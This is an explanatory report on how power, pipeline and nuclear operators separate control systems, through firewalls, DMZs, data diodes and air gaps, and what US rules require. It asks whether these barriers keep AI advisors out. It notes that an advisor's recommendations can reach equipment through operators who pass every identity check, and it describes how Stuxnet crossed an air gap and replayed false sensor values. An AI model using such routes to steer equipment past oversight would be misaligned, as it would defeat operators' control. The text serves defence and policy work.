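# Do air gaps and data diodes keep AI advisors out of critical industrial control?

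## How are control systems separated from other networks?

Operators of power grids, pipelines and industrial plants keep the computers that run their machinery apart from office networks and the internet. They disconnect the two, filter the links between them, or install hardware that lets data flow out but not in. These barriers may keep an AI system's software away from the controls and still let the system influence them easily if control room staff routinely carry out its recommendations, so software access and influence need separate answers.

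Operational technology (OT) means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to the information technology (IT) of an office. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) is the usual American reference on how OT works and how to protect it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as Special Publication 800-82, Revision 3.

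### From a sensor to the head office

On an oil pipeline, for example, a sensor at a pumping station measures the pressure and sends the value to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors or breakers. The PLC compares the value with a setpoint, the target pressure. If the pressure has drifted, the PLC adjusts a valve or pump speed, and the sensor measures again. This is closed-loop control, in which the controller's output changes the equipment without a person making each change. These loops run continuously, with cycle times that range from milliseconds to minutes, according to NIST.

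The loop needs no outside network, but the people who run the pipeline do because the station may be a day's drive from the control room. They use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), software that lets operators watch and command many controllers over long distances. A SCADA server polls each station by telephone line, fibre, radio or satellite at set intervals (NIST gives five seconds and sixty seconds as examples). The reading then appears on an operator's screen, called the human-machine interface. The operator can also use this screen to send the station a new setpoint.

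A database called the historian stores the reading for later analysis. People outside the control room also want it, including maintenance planners, schedulers and the accountants who bill for the oil. So a copy goes to the business network, and from there it can go to a supplier or a cloud service.

In a pure monitoring system, NIST explains, the sensors have no direct connection to any valve or switch, so a person reads the measurements and decides what to do. NIST still counts such a system as OT, "albeit with a human in the loop", because its purpose is to change something in the physical world. An AI advisor is an AI system that gives operators forecasts or recommendations but sends no commands to equipment, so it works in much the same way.

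The Purdue model numbers the levels along this path. Theodore Williams and colleagues at Purdue University developed it around 1990 to organise the computers of an industrial enterprise, and security engineers later used it to decide where to put barriers. It is still "a widely accepted framework", according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight US and foreign partner agencies.

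| Purdue level | What sits there | What happens to the pressure reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, pumps | The sensor measures it |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | The PLC compares it with the setpoint |
| 2 | SCADA and operator screens for a process or line | The operator sees it |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision, historians | The historian stores it |
| 4 and 5 | Business and corporate networks | Planners and accountants use a copy |

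Early operational technology (OT) was isolated and ran on specialised hardware with proprietary protocols. Then companies wanted production data in the office and remote access for their engineers, and manufacturers moved to standard computers, operating systems and network protocols. NIST says the newer systems have "significantly less isolation" than the ones they replaced.

Industrial control equipment is often hard to secure directly, so plants have to control what reaches it. Most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption, according to CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide from five US government bodies. A controller on such a network has little way to distinguish an operator's command from an intruder's. Components stay in service for decades, some without security support from the manufacturer. Many run almost continuously,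 so staff can install security fixes only in short maintenance windows. Even a routine network scan can knock an old device offline.

### Four grades of separation

Firewalls are the most common barrier between networks, and the weakest of those in common use. A firewall sits on the link between two networks and passes or blocks traffic according to rules its owner has written. NIST describes firewalls as typically the primary mechanism for protecting OT devices. It advises operators to allow connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at level 4 can never directly reach a controller at level 1. Operators differ a good deal in how they treat connections opened from inside the plant. NIST suggests making the rules for outbound connections as strict as those for inbound ones. An ordinary network connection carries replies whichever side opened it, so an outbound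 connection can also bring data in.

A firewall interferes little with the operator's daily work. The head office sees live data, updates come through, and a vendor's engineer can log in from another continent. But someone has to review the rules, and CISA wants boundary devices patched more often than the equipment behind them. Over-permissive rules can undo the isolation without anyone noticing, and a firewall between two zones does nothing about an intruder already inside one of them.

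Many operators therefore add a demilitarized zone (DMZ), a buffer network between OT and IT where connections from either side must end. The DMZ can hold a copy of the historian, so the plant can send readings to it and the office can read them without a direct connection between the two. Anyone working on the OT side from outside first logs in to a jump host, a secured computer in the DMZ, which CISA recommends as the only entry point for remote access. The jump host can require a second proof of identity, record the session and limit a vendor to an agreed maintenance window, none of which old controllers can do themselves.

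A DMZ still allows monitoring, updates and vendor support, but all of them become slower and require more machines and staff. For security software that needs frequent updates, CISA recommends a staging server in the DMZ that downloads them and passes them inward. It also tells operators not to connect the office and plant account systems, because attackers who steal shared office credentials can use them to move into the plant. Operators therefore have to administer two sets of accounts. A login that fails during an emergency is also a hazard. CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggests short-lived, strictly audited "break-glass" accounts.

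A one-way link goes further by using a data diode, hardware that physically lets data pass in only one direction. When the diode points outward, readings and logs still reach the head office and outside security analysts, so most monitoring still works. The operator loses services that need data to come back in. A turbine maker can watch its machine but cannot log in to adjust it, and updates have to arrive by another route. Security products that rely on two-way communication with the vendor's servers become impractical, and these now include most products for monitoring individual computers.

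The position of a one-way link matters as much as having one. NIST gives the example of a one-way gateway between levels 2 and 3, which may protect the field devices, controllers and operator screens from a compromise at any higher level. A site-wide system at level 3 may still calculate a better setpoint, but it cannot send the value down through the gateway, so somebody has to read it and type it in.

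The strongest form of separation is the air gap, in which a control system has no network connection to other networks. Nobody outside can see live data, staff have to carry logs out by hand, and the vendor's engineer has to travel to the site. It is also harder to keep an inventory of the network because, according to CISA, automated tools may produce only partial results there. Updates arrive on removable media or a visiting laptop. CISA describes removable media as a significant route of attack on OT because so many of these systems can't be reached any other way. It asks operators to verify signatures on the data, restrict who may use the devices and audit that use.

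This order of strength therefore applies only to network connections. A plant that removes its last cable and then brings in files on memory sticks has replaced a path it could monitor continuously with one that depends on people following a procedure. CISA refers to a "false sense of isolation" and advises buyers to avoid components that rely only on an air gap or segmented network for security. Disconnecting during an incident also carries risk if a process has come to depend on outside data, because cutting the link can stop production or cause an accident. CISA wants operators to agree beforehand on who may disconnect what, and to design each zone so that its critical functions can run on their own.

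Large sites mix different degrees of separation. One plant may have a firewall around its building controls, a DMZ for its historian, and full physical separation for its safety instrumented system, the separate controller that brings a process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set limit. It is therefore of little use to call a plant "air-gapped" without specifying which part has the gap.

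### What the rules require

American rules differ most in what an operator must prove. A grid company has to justify each connection across the boundary. A nuclear plant has to keep outside traffic away from its most important systems, usually by letting data flow out but not in. A pipeline company has to show that its OT can keep running when its IT has been compromised.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's standards, which bind owners and operators of the high-voltage system once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The standard on network separation is CIP-005, currently in force as CIP-005-7. It centers on the electronic security perimeter, a logical border around the networks that connect important control systems. Traffic may cross only at identified access points, and the utility must record a reason for each permission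 it grants and block all other traffic.

FERC approved the successor, NERC's *CIP-005-8*, on March 19, 2026, in Order No. 919, *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). It takes effect on July 1, 2028, according to the *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards. Utilities may adopt it sooner. The requirement is much the same as before. Utilities must permit only needed communications through the perimeter, document why they are needed, and deny the rest. A well-maintained firewall can meet this requirement, and neither version requires utilities to install a one-way link or disconnect their control systems from other networks.

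CIP-005-8 effectively requires a jump host for remote access. Anyone connecting from outside must go through an "Intermediate System", using encryption and multi-factor authentication. The utility must be able to identify active vendor sessions and end them. The Intermediate System may not share processors or memory with the systems it protects.

The standard has exceptions, some of them large. It does not cover the time-critical signals between protection devices, which have to trip a breaker in a fraction of a second, or the communication links between separate perimeters. It also does not apply to companies whose systems are all low-impact. Low-impact systems come under a different standard. FERC (2026) approved a stronger version of it, CIP-003-11, at the same time as Order No. 919. IESO's *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026), a schedule from Ontario's grid operator, lists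 that version as taking effect there in July 2029.

A new standard changes the nature of the border in 2028. Earlier standards assumed that an auditor could tell which side of the border each physical device was on. That assumption fails with virtualization, in which one physical machine runs several software versions of a computer, because these virtual machines can move between servers within a day. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), an analysis from a law firm that advises utilities, describes a shift from physical devices to logical boundaries and points where software enforces a policy. The firm sees security benefits in dividing the network more finely. It also warns that mistakes in configuring shared hardware can have wider consequences, and that the software managing the virtual machines becomes a critical component. Under the new standard, two systems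 on opposite sides of a perimeter may share a physical machine, separated by a configuration file rather than an air gap.

FERC approved the package with one reservation, about exceptions for old equipment that cannot meet the standards. Until now, a utility with such equipment had to apply for an exception and propose a comparably secure alternative. NERC replaced this procedure with the phrase "per system capability" in nine requirements and added the phrase to six more. A utility that can show its device cannot perform a required action may now choose an equally effective alternative without applying for approval. FERC objected that these exceptions would escape oversight. It ordered NERC to set criteria for them, make utilities report each use, and send the commission an annual summary, but it did not require advance approval.

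Regulators have also stopped assuming that the perimeter holds. FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) approved a requirement to monitor traffic inside the perimeter, which becomes enforceable on October 1, 2028. Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* reports adequate network monitoring in only 46 percent of the OT environments the company assessed. Dragos sells such monitoring and its clients are not a random sample, so the figure is better evidence that a gap exists than of how large it is.

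Nuclear plants separate their control systems more strictly. Pawar, Lawrence and colleagues, writing for the security vendor Xage, describe three layers of regulation and guidance. The first is a binding Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulation, 10 CFR 73.54. The second is Regulatory Guide 5.71, in which NRC staff describe acceptable ways to comply. The third is NEI 08-09, a template from the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute. The NRC issued the current version of the guide, Revision 1, in February 2023 as *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors*. The regulation requires "high assurance" of protection against cyberattack, but in a draft of the revised guide, NRC staff treat that phrase as equivalent to "reasonable assurance".

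For nuclear plants, one-way boundaries come from the NRC staff's guide and the NEI 08-09 template. The guide's model architecture has levels 0 to 4, numbered in the opposite direction to Purdue's, with the systems most important for safety and security at level 4. Data may flow from level 4 to level 3 and from level 3 to level 2, but a system at a lower level may not open a connection to a higher one. In NEI 08-09, the corresponding barrier is a data diode or an air gap. The guide is not binding by itself, but each plant must submit a cybersecurity plan for NRC approval. The approved plan becomes a condition of the plant's licence, so a plant that has promised a one-way boundary must keep it.

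These rules may loosen. In June 2026, NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed revising the commission's security regulations under an executive order on reforming the agency. NRC officials say the proposal would turn several prescriptive rules into performance-based ones, which set a required result and let the plant choose the method. The current rules remain in force until the commission adopts a final rule.

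Pipelines had no binding federal cybersecurity rules until 2021. In May of that year, a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline's business network led the company to shut down its fuel line, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) responded with security directives. The Pipeline-2021-02 series covers network separation. Since its 2022 revision, it has prescribed outcomes and left operators to choose between a firewall and a diode. Operators that TSA has designated as critical must divide their networks so that OT can keep working safely if IT is compromised, and vice versa. They must also list every external connection to their OT and every way OT and IT depend on each other, and TSA must approve their plans. The directives expire, and TSA reissues them, usually every year, with a new letter suffix, so companies have to check which version is in force. In November 2024, TSA proposed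 a permanent rule along similar lines.

The requirement about dependence gets too little attention. Even with a sound barrier between two networks, the business on one side may be unable to run without the other, and this dependence can't be found by checking firewall settings. For instance, the control room may need the office's scheduling system to know what to pump.

Outside these sectors, and to supplement the binding rules within them, engineers use two voluntary documents. One is IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial control systems. It divides a plant into zones, which are groups of components with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the communication paths between them. Waterfall Security's *Cybersecurity in Power Generation* (2024), from a company that sells one-way gateways, lists firewalls and one-way gateways as the usual guards on a conduit.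 The designer gives each zone a target security level from 1, for protection against casual or accidental misuse, to 4, for protection against a skilled attacker with large resources. Because zones group equipment by how much protection it needs, while Purdue levels group it by its job, two controllers at the same Purdue level can be behind very different barriers.

NIST's guide prescribes even less. The typical layered defence it describes includes a DMZ and some logical separation between the corporate and OT networks, using a firewall or a one-way gateway. It also recommends that operators consider where physical separation may be necessary. NIST tells readers not to use the guide purely as a checklist. Revision 3 is still current, although NIST noted in July 2024 that it had identified possible corrections.

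None of these rules and standards imposes a general ban on data leaving the plant. Even the nuclear architecture, with its one-way boundaries, lets readings out. An AI system on a business network can therefore receive a lot of information about a process without having an electronic path back to it.

### What zero trust adds

CISA and its partners published their zero-trust guide, written mainly for federal bodies, on April 29, 2026. The guide is not binding, but it marks a change in official American advice about what to expect from a barrier. Under zero trust, defenders do not trust any user or device simply because of where it is on a network. They assume that an intruder is already inside and check each request for access on its merits.

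The agencies still consider the perimeter important, although applying this strictly would make it a minor matter. They call network segmentation one of the most effective controls in OT and often the primary line of defence. They describe well-designed OT traffic as mainly one-way, with control systems pushing data out and accepting few connections in. They still see a role for diodes, DMZs and jump hosts, but they reject building a barrier once and then trusting everything behind it. They want operators to treat segmentation as a policy to be continually enforced and tested.

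In practice, that means more and smaller barriers. The guide describes dividing the OT network to keep control systems away from safety systems, setting permissions for who may read or write a single data point in a PLC, and ending a vendor's access after a few hours. When CISA (2026) announced the guide, it also emphasized supply chains and knowing what equipment a site has, since a diode doesn't protect against a component that arrives already compromised.

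It is doubtful how much of this can be applied at the lowest levels. In 2023, NIST concluded that zero trust might be impractical for some PLCs and operator screens, and suggested applying it at levels 3 to 5 and in the DMZ. The 2026 guide mostly accepts this. Where a controller cannot check identities, CISA recommends compensating measures around it, such as putting a jump host in front of it or monitoring it passively. On time-critical links, CISA prefers digital signatures to full encryption, partly so that an expired certificate cannot halt a plant. Replacing old equipment is the lasting remedy, but it will take a long time because components last for decades.

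Most of these controls check who is making a request, from which machine and with what permission. An authorised operator who enters a new setpoint from the proper console passes all of them, regardless of what persuaded the operator to choose that value. The guide describes one technique that examines the command itself, called specification-based detection. Engineers define the range of valid behaviour for a process in advance, and the monitoring system flags anything outside it. This might catch a dangerous setpoint, but it would not flag a poor one within the permitted range.

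## What does a data diode guarantee?

A data diode blocks commands by removing the physical means of delivering them. It does not check who sent a command or whether the value in it is sensible. An ordinary fibre-optic link has two strands of glass, one for each direction. Each end has a transmitter that turns data into light and a receiver that turns light back into data. In a diode that points outward from a plant, a single strand joins the two ends, and the plant's end can only transmit while the office end can only receive. A purpose-built device has no transmitter at the office end, so nothing there can produce a signal for the plant.

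### Why ordinary network traffic fails

The hardware is simple enough to build from off-the-shelf parts. Most of the difficulty is in making ordinary equipment work without replies. *Tactical Data Diodes in Industrial Automation and Control Systems* (Scott, 2015) describes a diode built from $155 of network components. When Scott unplugged one of the two fibres to make the link one-way, it went dead, because his converters needed incoming light to register a connection. He had to add a third converter to shine light into the sender's empty port. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes a diode built from about $70 of parts, which solves the same problem with a splitter that loops some of the sender's light back to it.

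The next obstacle is that most network programs use TCP, the internet's standard method of reliable delivery, which requires two-way communication. Before any data moves, the sender requests a connection, the receiver accepts and the sender confirms. The receiver then acknowledges data as it arrives, and the sender resends anything unacknowledged. Across a diode, the request arrives but the reply cannot return, so the connection never opens.

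A simpler method, UDP, sends packets of data without first setting up a connection, but many programs that use it still wait for replies. Scott tried a basic file-transfer program of this kind. It sent its opening request, got no acknowledgment, retried a few times and stopped. He had to write a replacement that paused briefly after each packet and then sent the next one without needing a reply.

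Because a data diode blocks replies, the sender cannot detect which data was lost. Story and den Besten measured the losses by sending a gigabit of random data across their diode thousands of times and comparing what arrived with what they had sent. In their baseline tests on Linux, 99.99 percent of the lost packets had crossed the fibre safely but were dropped because the receiving program was too slow to collect them before its buffer overflowed. With netcat, a common tool that has no protection against loss, only 93.89 percent of transfers arrived intact. The French cybersecurity agency's program, lidi, adds repair data from which the receiver can reconstruct missing packets. With its default settings, 99.29 percent of transfers succeeded, and all of them did once the repair data reached half the size of the original.

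Story and den Besten's own program, pydiode, sends every packet twice, with some distance between the copies because the losses came in clusters. None of the 40,000 duplicated transfers on Linux failed, though at full speed each took about twice as long as a single sending. That is a good result, but a plant that exported a batch every minute would make 40,000 transfers in four weeks. The receiver can detect a damaged file by its checksum, a short code calculated from the contents, but it cannot request another copy. Story and den Besten report that commercial vendors publish no reliability data, so a buyer cannot easily tell whether an expensive product does better.

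### Copying the historian outward

Commercial products hide all this from the plant's other software by putting a computer on each side of the diode. NIST's glossary calls the combination of hardware and software a *unidirectional gateway*. The hardware is physically unable to send anything back to the source network, and the software copies databases and imitates the servers that other programs expect to find.

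The plant's historian has just stored the pipeline's pressure reading. A proxy, a computer that stands in for the one on the far side of the diode, collects the reading over a normal two-way connection, so the historian gets its acknowledgments from this proxy, a few metres away. The proxy removes the traffic that managed the connection, adds redundancy and sends the reading across the diode. A second proxy on the far side rebuilds the data and writes it to a replica of the historian, typically in the DMZ or on the office network. *Data Diodes* (Niedermaier, 2026), a set of teaching notes, gives this as the basic pattern for exporting plant data.

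Planners, accountants and any AI advisor on the business side can then query the replica with ordinary software, because both ends of that connection are outside the plant. An intruder who takes over the replica can read, falsify or delete it without affecting the original historian.

Vendors disagree about what to call these products. In *Role of Data Diodes in the Evolving Landscape of OT Cybersecurity*, an article for an industry alliance, Ahmed (2023) treats "data diode" and "unidirectional gateway" as synonyms. Owl Cyber Defense (2020), which sells data diodes, says gateways fall short of the certification for true diodes and rely on technology designed for two-way use. Waterfall Security, which sells gateways, warns buyers instead about "unidirectional firewalls" and products made entirely of software. Each company draws the distinction in a way that favors its own product. A buyer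 can largely ignore the label and ask whether the hardware could carry a signal back if an attacker controlled all the software.

### The exact guarantee

If the hardware passes that test, the diode guarantees that no network message can travel back through it. This holds even if intruders control the networks on both sides and the proxies have undiscovered flaws. An administrator can't disable the guarantee by mistake, because no setting can make up for the missing transmitter. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) accepts that attackers may control some machines on the power grid's newer networks, and relies on the diode to stop those machines from sending false commands to older field equipment.

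This guarantee is stronger than any firewall's. A firewall is software, and an attacker who finds a flaw in it may be able to rewrite its rules. Story and den Besten note that AI is speeding up the discovery of such flaws, which makes it more attractive to have a barrier that doesn't depend on flawless software.

In support of diodes, Story and den Besten cite the Biba integrity model of 1977, which implies that less trusted systems cannot compromise a trusted system that cannot receive information from them. A diode meets that condition for only one route into the trusted system, so the guarantee also depends on blocking every other route.

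The physics of a data diode is a much better reason for confidence in it than its track record. Scott wrote in 2015 that there were no reported cases of anyone bypassing a diode to get two-way traffic. The Hague Security Delta's *Understanding the Strategic and Technical Significance of Technology for Security* (2021), a Dutch policy study, repeats the claim, citing Scott, and adds that few organisations use the technology. Scott also lists the difficulty of getting an industrial unit to experiment on as one of the diode's protections. A clean record is weak evidence when the device is rare and few attackers can study it.

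### What the guarantee leaves out

Most obviously, the guarantee doesn't cover other connections. A forgotten modem, a wireless link or a firewall installed next to the diode for convenience gives traffic another way in, even when the diode itself is working perfectly. Ahmed warns that employees may open such side channels deliberately or without realising it.

Files can still enter by hand, on visiting engineers' laptops or memory sticks, which is broadly how Stuxnet entered an isolated plant. Someone who can reach the diode can also tamper with it. In Story and den Besten's version, the receiving converter still has a working transmit port, which they covered with electrical tape. That is adequate for a laboratory, but the diode's physical guarantee also depends on keeping the hardware in a locked cabinet.

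Software updates are harder to deal with because plant staff want to install them. Staff will carry a supplier's update past an outward diode themselves, so the diode will not stop one that is malicious or faulty. NIST advises operators to try patches on a test system first and to have a recovery plan ready, but the diode does not help with either.

The diode also does not guarantee that the exported data is correct. NIST points out that many sensors and other field devices cannot prove their identity, so someone with access to them may be able to alter, replay or invent readings. The diode transmits a false pressure reading just as it would a correct one. Lost packets can also leave gaps in the replica, even when every sensor is working properly. Any person or software that analyses the replica is therefore working from data that may contain these errors.

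An outward diode also does not keep the plant's data secret, as Ahmed acknowledges, because its purpose is to let data out. Malware that entered on a memory stick might use the link to send stolen information to the attacker.

A data diode does not restrict what people do with the information it passes. A planner may read the replica, decide that the pressure is too low and telephone the control room, where an operator raises the setpoint. The planner has then changed the process without breaking the guarantee, because no network message went back through the diode.

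### Outward, inward and both

A diode's direction determines what it protects. *Private sector cyber resilience and the role of data diodes*, by the security consultancy NCC Group, distinguishes "protecting assets" from "protecting secrets". A power station protects its assets with a diode that only lets data out. An intelligence agency protects its secrets with a diode that only lets data into its classified network, so nothing can leak back through it.

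An inward diode would be a poor choice for protecting controllers. Scott explains that attacks can still enter through it, although the attacker gets no information back and can't tell whether an attack worked. That may frustrate a spy, but someone who only wants to open a valve doesn't need a reply. Scott sees an industrial use for inward diodes where a vital machine is already infected and the operator can't take it offline. The diode lets commands and updates reach the machine and prevents the infection from spreading back through the link.

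Many plants need some data to come in as well as go out, and the usual proposal is to add a second diode pointing the other way. Owl Cyber Defense (2019) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security advises replacing two-way connections with outward pushes wherever possible, and bringing patches in through a dedicated one-way connection. Ahmed suggests much stricter controls on the inward path than on the outward one. The operator could place two inward diodes in series with a DMZ between them, and keep the path switched off until it is needed.

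Each diode in such a pair still passes data in only one direction. But the plant accepts information from a less trusted network, so it no longer meets the condition in the Biba model. Protection against a harmful file depends on the software that inspects incoming data and the people who approve it, and both can fail. An attacker who got malware past those checks could send it instructions through the inward diode and might collect the results through the outward one. The pair can therefore act as a two-way connection, though a slower one that is easier to police.

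How much protection the operator gives up depends on what the inward link carries and how often. A path that opens once a month for digitally signed patches is a limited exception. If the same path carries setpoints all day from an optimisation program in the cloud, and the controllers apply them automatically, that program is controlling the plant. Owl Cyber Defense's *7 Myths About Data Diodes* tells customers that diodes can support two-way protocols "without a problem". That may well be true of compatibility, but a buyer should not assume that the inward path is still closed.

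### The Pentagon's trial and nuclear use

The best-documented trial of a cheap industrial diode comes from the US defense department's Environmental Security Technology Certification Program (ESTCP), which tests new technology on military sites. Between 2019 and 2022, it evaluated a diode made by Fend, a small American company, for collecting data from building control systems. Fend and an Army Corps of Engineers research laboratory led the project.

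*Physical Cybersecurity*, a 2021 presentation by Fend's Colin Dunn and the Corps' Tapan Patel, describes three kinds of test. Army and Navy teams tried to penetrate, disrupt or disable the device. The laboratory checked whether it could carry four protocols common in building and industrial systems. The project team also installed diodes in working buildings to see how they held up over time.

The diode carried all four protocols and ran continuously in the buildings. SERDP-ESTCP, the defense research office behind the trial, reports that it withstood the attack tests, which included attempts to send information through it in reverse. According to the office's project summary, some equipment needed extra hardware to convert its data into a supported format, some data-heavy projects might exceed the device's capacity, and a diode might not suit systems that need a two-way connection.

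Under some of the military's energy-saving contracts, staff had been travelling to sites to retrieve hard drives. Each trip cost thousands of dollars, and the data they brought back could be six months old. According to the project summary, a diode could supply a continuous stream of data for less than the cost of one trip, and cheap diodes should make cloud-based analytics and machine learning available to sites that had been behind an air gap.

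Fend had an interest in the outcome, and OPSWAT, which now sells Fend's diodes, uses the trial in its marketing. The attack results deserve more weight than the rest because military teams ran the tests. They support the claim that data cannot go backwards through this device. They are much less informative about a refinery or a grid control centre, where there may be more data, more other links and worse consequences from a mistake.

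Nuclear plants have used diodes for far longer, encouraged by the regulatory guidance on one-way boundaries. Story and den Besten write that most diodes are used in nuclear power and classified government networks. The nuclear experience shows that a complex plant can operate with a one-way boundary. But a nuclear plant has a large staff on site at all hours, while a remote pumping station may have nobody.

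### Cost, remote support and patching

The standard objection to data diodes has been their price. Established diodes often cost more than $100,000 per connection, according to SERDP-ESTCP, while Scott put an ordinary firewall at $1,000 or more in 2015. The Hague Security Delta collected estimates ranging from €15,000 for the cheapest certified configuration to €150,000. Since the basic parts cost about $70, most of the money evidently goes to things other than the one-way link, such as certification, rugged construction, software and support.

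These extras matter in a plant. Scott said his home-made diode was not fit for critical industrial work, and some security professionals interviewed or cited in the Dutch study distrust cheap models generally. The ESTCP trial is a reason not to dismiss every cheap model. Diode engineers also argue that diodes, though expensive to buy, have low running costs because nobody has to maintain and audit a long list of firewall rules.

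They also argue that a diode helps with patching, because its lack of a transmitter for return traffic is a physical protection that needs no security updates, and because it can shield old machines that no longer receive any. Owl goes further and says that its diodes need no patches or other maintenance once they are running. Scott is more cautious, noting that most commercial gateways rely on Linux servers, which become a weakness if the operator doesn't keep them up to date. OPSWAT also sells diodes, but it tells customers to combine them with patching, strong authentication and intrusion detection. The cautious view is more convincing for any product with proxies, because a flaw in the outer proxy could let an attacker corrupt the data that the office relies on, even though it wouldn't let them into the plant through the diode.

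Of the objections to diodes, the loss of remote support has the least satisfactory answer. Niedermaier advises against diodes where engineers need remote access. Ahmed considers the loss minor for most critical operations, because physical equipment usually requires staff on site anyway. That is plausible for a refinery or a power station, but less so for a pipeline with stations a day's drive apart or a small water utility that depends on a contractor in another city. Such operators may install a diode for their data but keep a separate two-way line for the contractor, and the diode's guarantee does not cover that line.

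## How did Stuxnet reach an isolated plant?

Stuxnet was malware designed to damage centrifuges at Natanz, a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. It was built to reach controllers that had no internet connection, and people have cited it since its discovery in 2010 as proof that air gaps do not work. Journalists who interviewed officials attribute it to the United States and Israel. Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, cautions that the sources on the operation are "opaque and selectively available". The code is firmer evidence because several analysts have reverse-engineered it and can check each other's findings.

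A centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to separate out the form of uranium that can fuel a reactor or, after much more enrichment, a bomb. Natanz ran its centrifuges in linked groups of 164, called cascades. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), an analysis by a control-system security consultant, describes the Iranian model, the IR-1, as an obsolete design that broke often. Iran coped by building spares in bulk and adding a protection system that isolated failing machines and released excess gas pressure.

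### Two versions

Stuxnet came in two main versions, and mixing them up causes much of the confusion about it. *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec, reports that the early version was in development by November 2005 and circulating by November 2007. It closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside centrifuges and strain their rotors. It could spread only through the project files that engineers use to program controllers, so someone had to put it on an engineer's computer directly or pass along an infected file, perhaps on a memory stick. A copy appeared in 2007 on VirusTotal, a site where antivirus companies examine suspicious files, but nobody recognised it as malware for about six years.

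The later version, whose oldest known sample dates from June 2009, attacked the speed of the rotors. It ran them too fast for 15 minutes, waited about a month, then slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up to speed. This version could copy itself between Windows computers on a local network and onto memory sticks, so it no longer depended on someone opening the right project file. Langner infers that the attackers had lost their direct access to the people who worked on the controllers, or never had it for this part of the plant, and needed software that could get there on its own.

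### Who carried it in

Engineers usually program industrial controllers from an ordinary Windows computer, often a laptop they plug in at the control cabinet. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, whose fullest edition appeared in February 2011, describes a likely path to such a computer. The attackers introduce the malware through a willing or unwitting contractor or insider. It spreads through the office network, then reaches the isolated programming computer on a removable drive. Symantec labels this scenario speculation, although the code has the features it would require.

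Symantec has better evidence for where the later version started. Each copy recorded the computers it had passed through, and the company collected 3,280 copies. It traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at five organisations with a presence in Iran, between June 2009 and May 2010. At one organisation, somebody had put the same infected memory stick into three computers. At another, the first infection came twelve hours after the attackers finished building that copy, which suggests that they had a quick way of reaching that organisation.

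The Russian security company Kaspersky later matched some of these records to firms, including Behpajooh and Foolad Technic, two developers of industrial automation systems in Isfahan. The infected computer at Behpajooh changed its network address within a week, which suggests it was a laptop that connected to the office network only occasionally. Kaspersky's researchers also found Kalaye Electric, the main manufacturer of the IR-1, among the early victims. They thought it was a reasonable choice for the first link in the infection chain, TechCentral.ie reports.

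These firms are plausible carriers, but none of the analyses identifies the laptop or memory stick that carried Stuxnet to the controllers. Langner is confident that contractors brought it in, because they had legitimate access to the plant and weaker security than the plant. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, suggest that the plant's own staff may have brought it in from infected personal computers. All three worked for the Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank that follows Iran's nuclear programme.

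The journalists Zetter and Modderkolk (2019) gave a different account in *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran*. They reported that the Dutch intelligence service had recruited an Iranian engineer, who got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic for a front company. He supplied information about the plant and later helped to deliver the malware. According to SC Media's *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel plant Stuxnet*, their sources said he either used a memory stick himself or infected the computer of an engineer at the plant.

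In January 2024, the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant gave a different account. According to Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program*, it named the agent as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer who worked in Dubai for a company that serviced Iran's oil and gas industry. One of the newspaper's sources said that the malware was on a water pump he had installed at Natanz. SecurityWeek reports Langner's objection that a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet. The objection is strong, because both versions of Stuxnet needed a Windows computer to reach a controller, and the pump story does not mention one. Van Sabben may still have been at Natanz and helped in some other way.

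Both the spy and the contractors may have carried Stuxnet into the plant. De Volkskrant dates van Sabben's mission to 2007, when only the early version existed, which had to be delivered by hand. Costin Raiu, a malware researcher, has also suggested that van Sabben installed that version, according to Hackread's *Dutch Intel Agent Deployed Stuxnet via Water Pump to Disable Iran's Nukes*. Symantec's records begin in June 2009 and concern the self-spreading version. An agent in 2007 and infected contractors two years later would fit the two designs, but nobody has confirmed that both were involved.

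Stuxnet also spread beyond the plant. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran. Langner says the contractors also carried it out, by plugging the same laptops in at other clients' sites. Symantec likewise attributes the spread to contact between partner organisations. A popular explanation is that an engineer's laptop caught the malware from a controller at Natanz and released it when he went online. Langner says this is impossible because an infected controller held only the sabotage code, which could not infect a laptop.

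### What the operators saw

According to Langner, the early version of Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and replayed them to the control room in a loop while the pressure rose. The operators' screens showed a normal process, and any alarm software that relied on the same values would not have raised an alarm. The controller's own program also received the false values, so it did not release the pressure. The Langner Group's *Matching Langner's Stuxnet analysis and Symantec's dossier update* (2011) reports that Symantec verified the finding about prerecorded data.

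The later version used a cruder method. It suspended the controller's normal program for up to an hour, which also stopped the routine that refreshed the speed values in the controller's memory. A screen displaying those values would have shown the last normal speed throughout. Rotor speed is supposed to stay constant, so a frozen number would have looked right. Langner is not sure that Natanz had such a screen in its control room.

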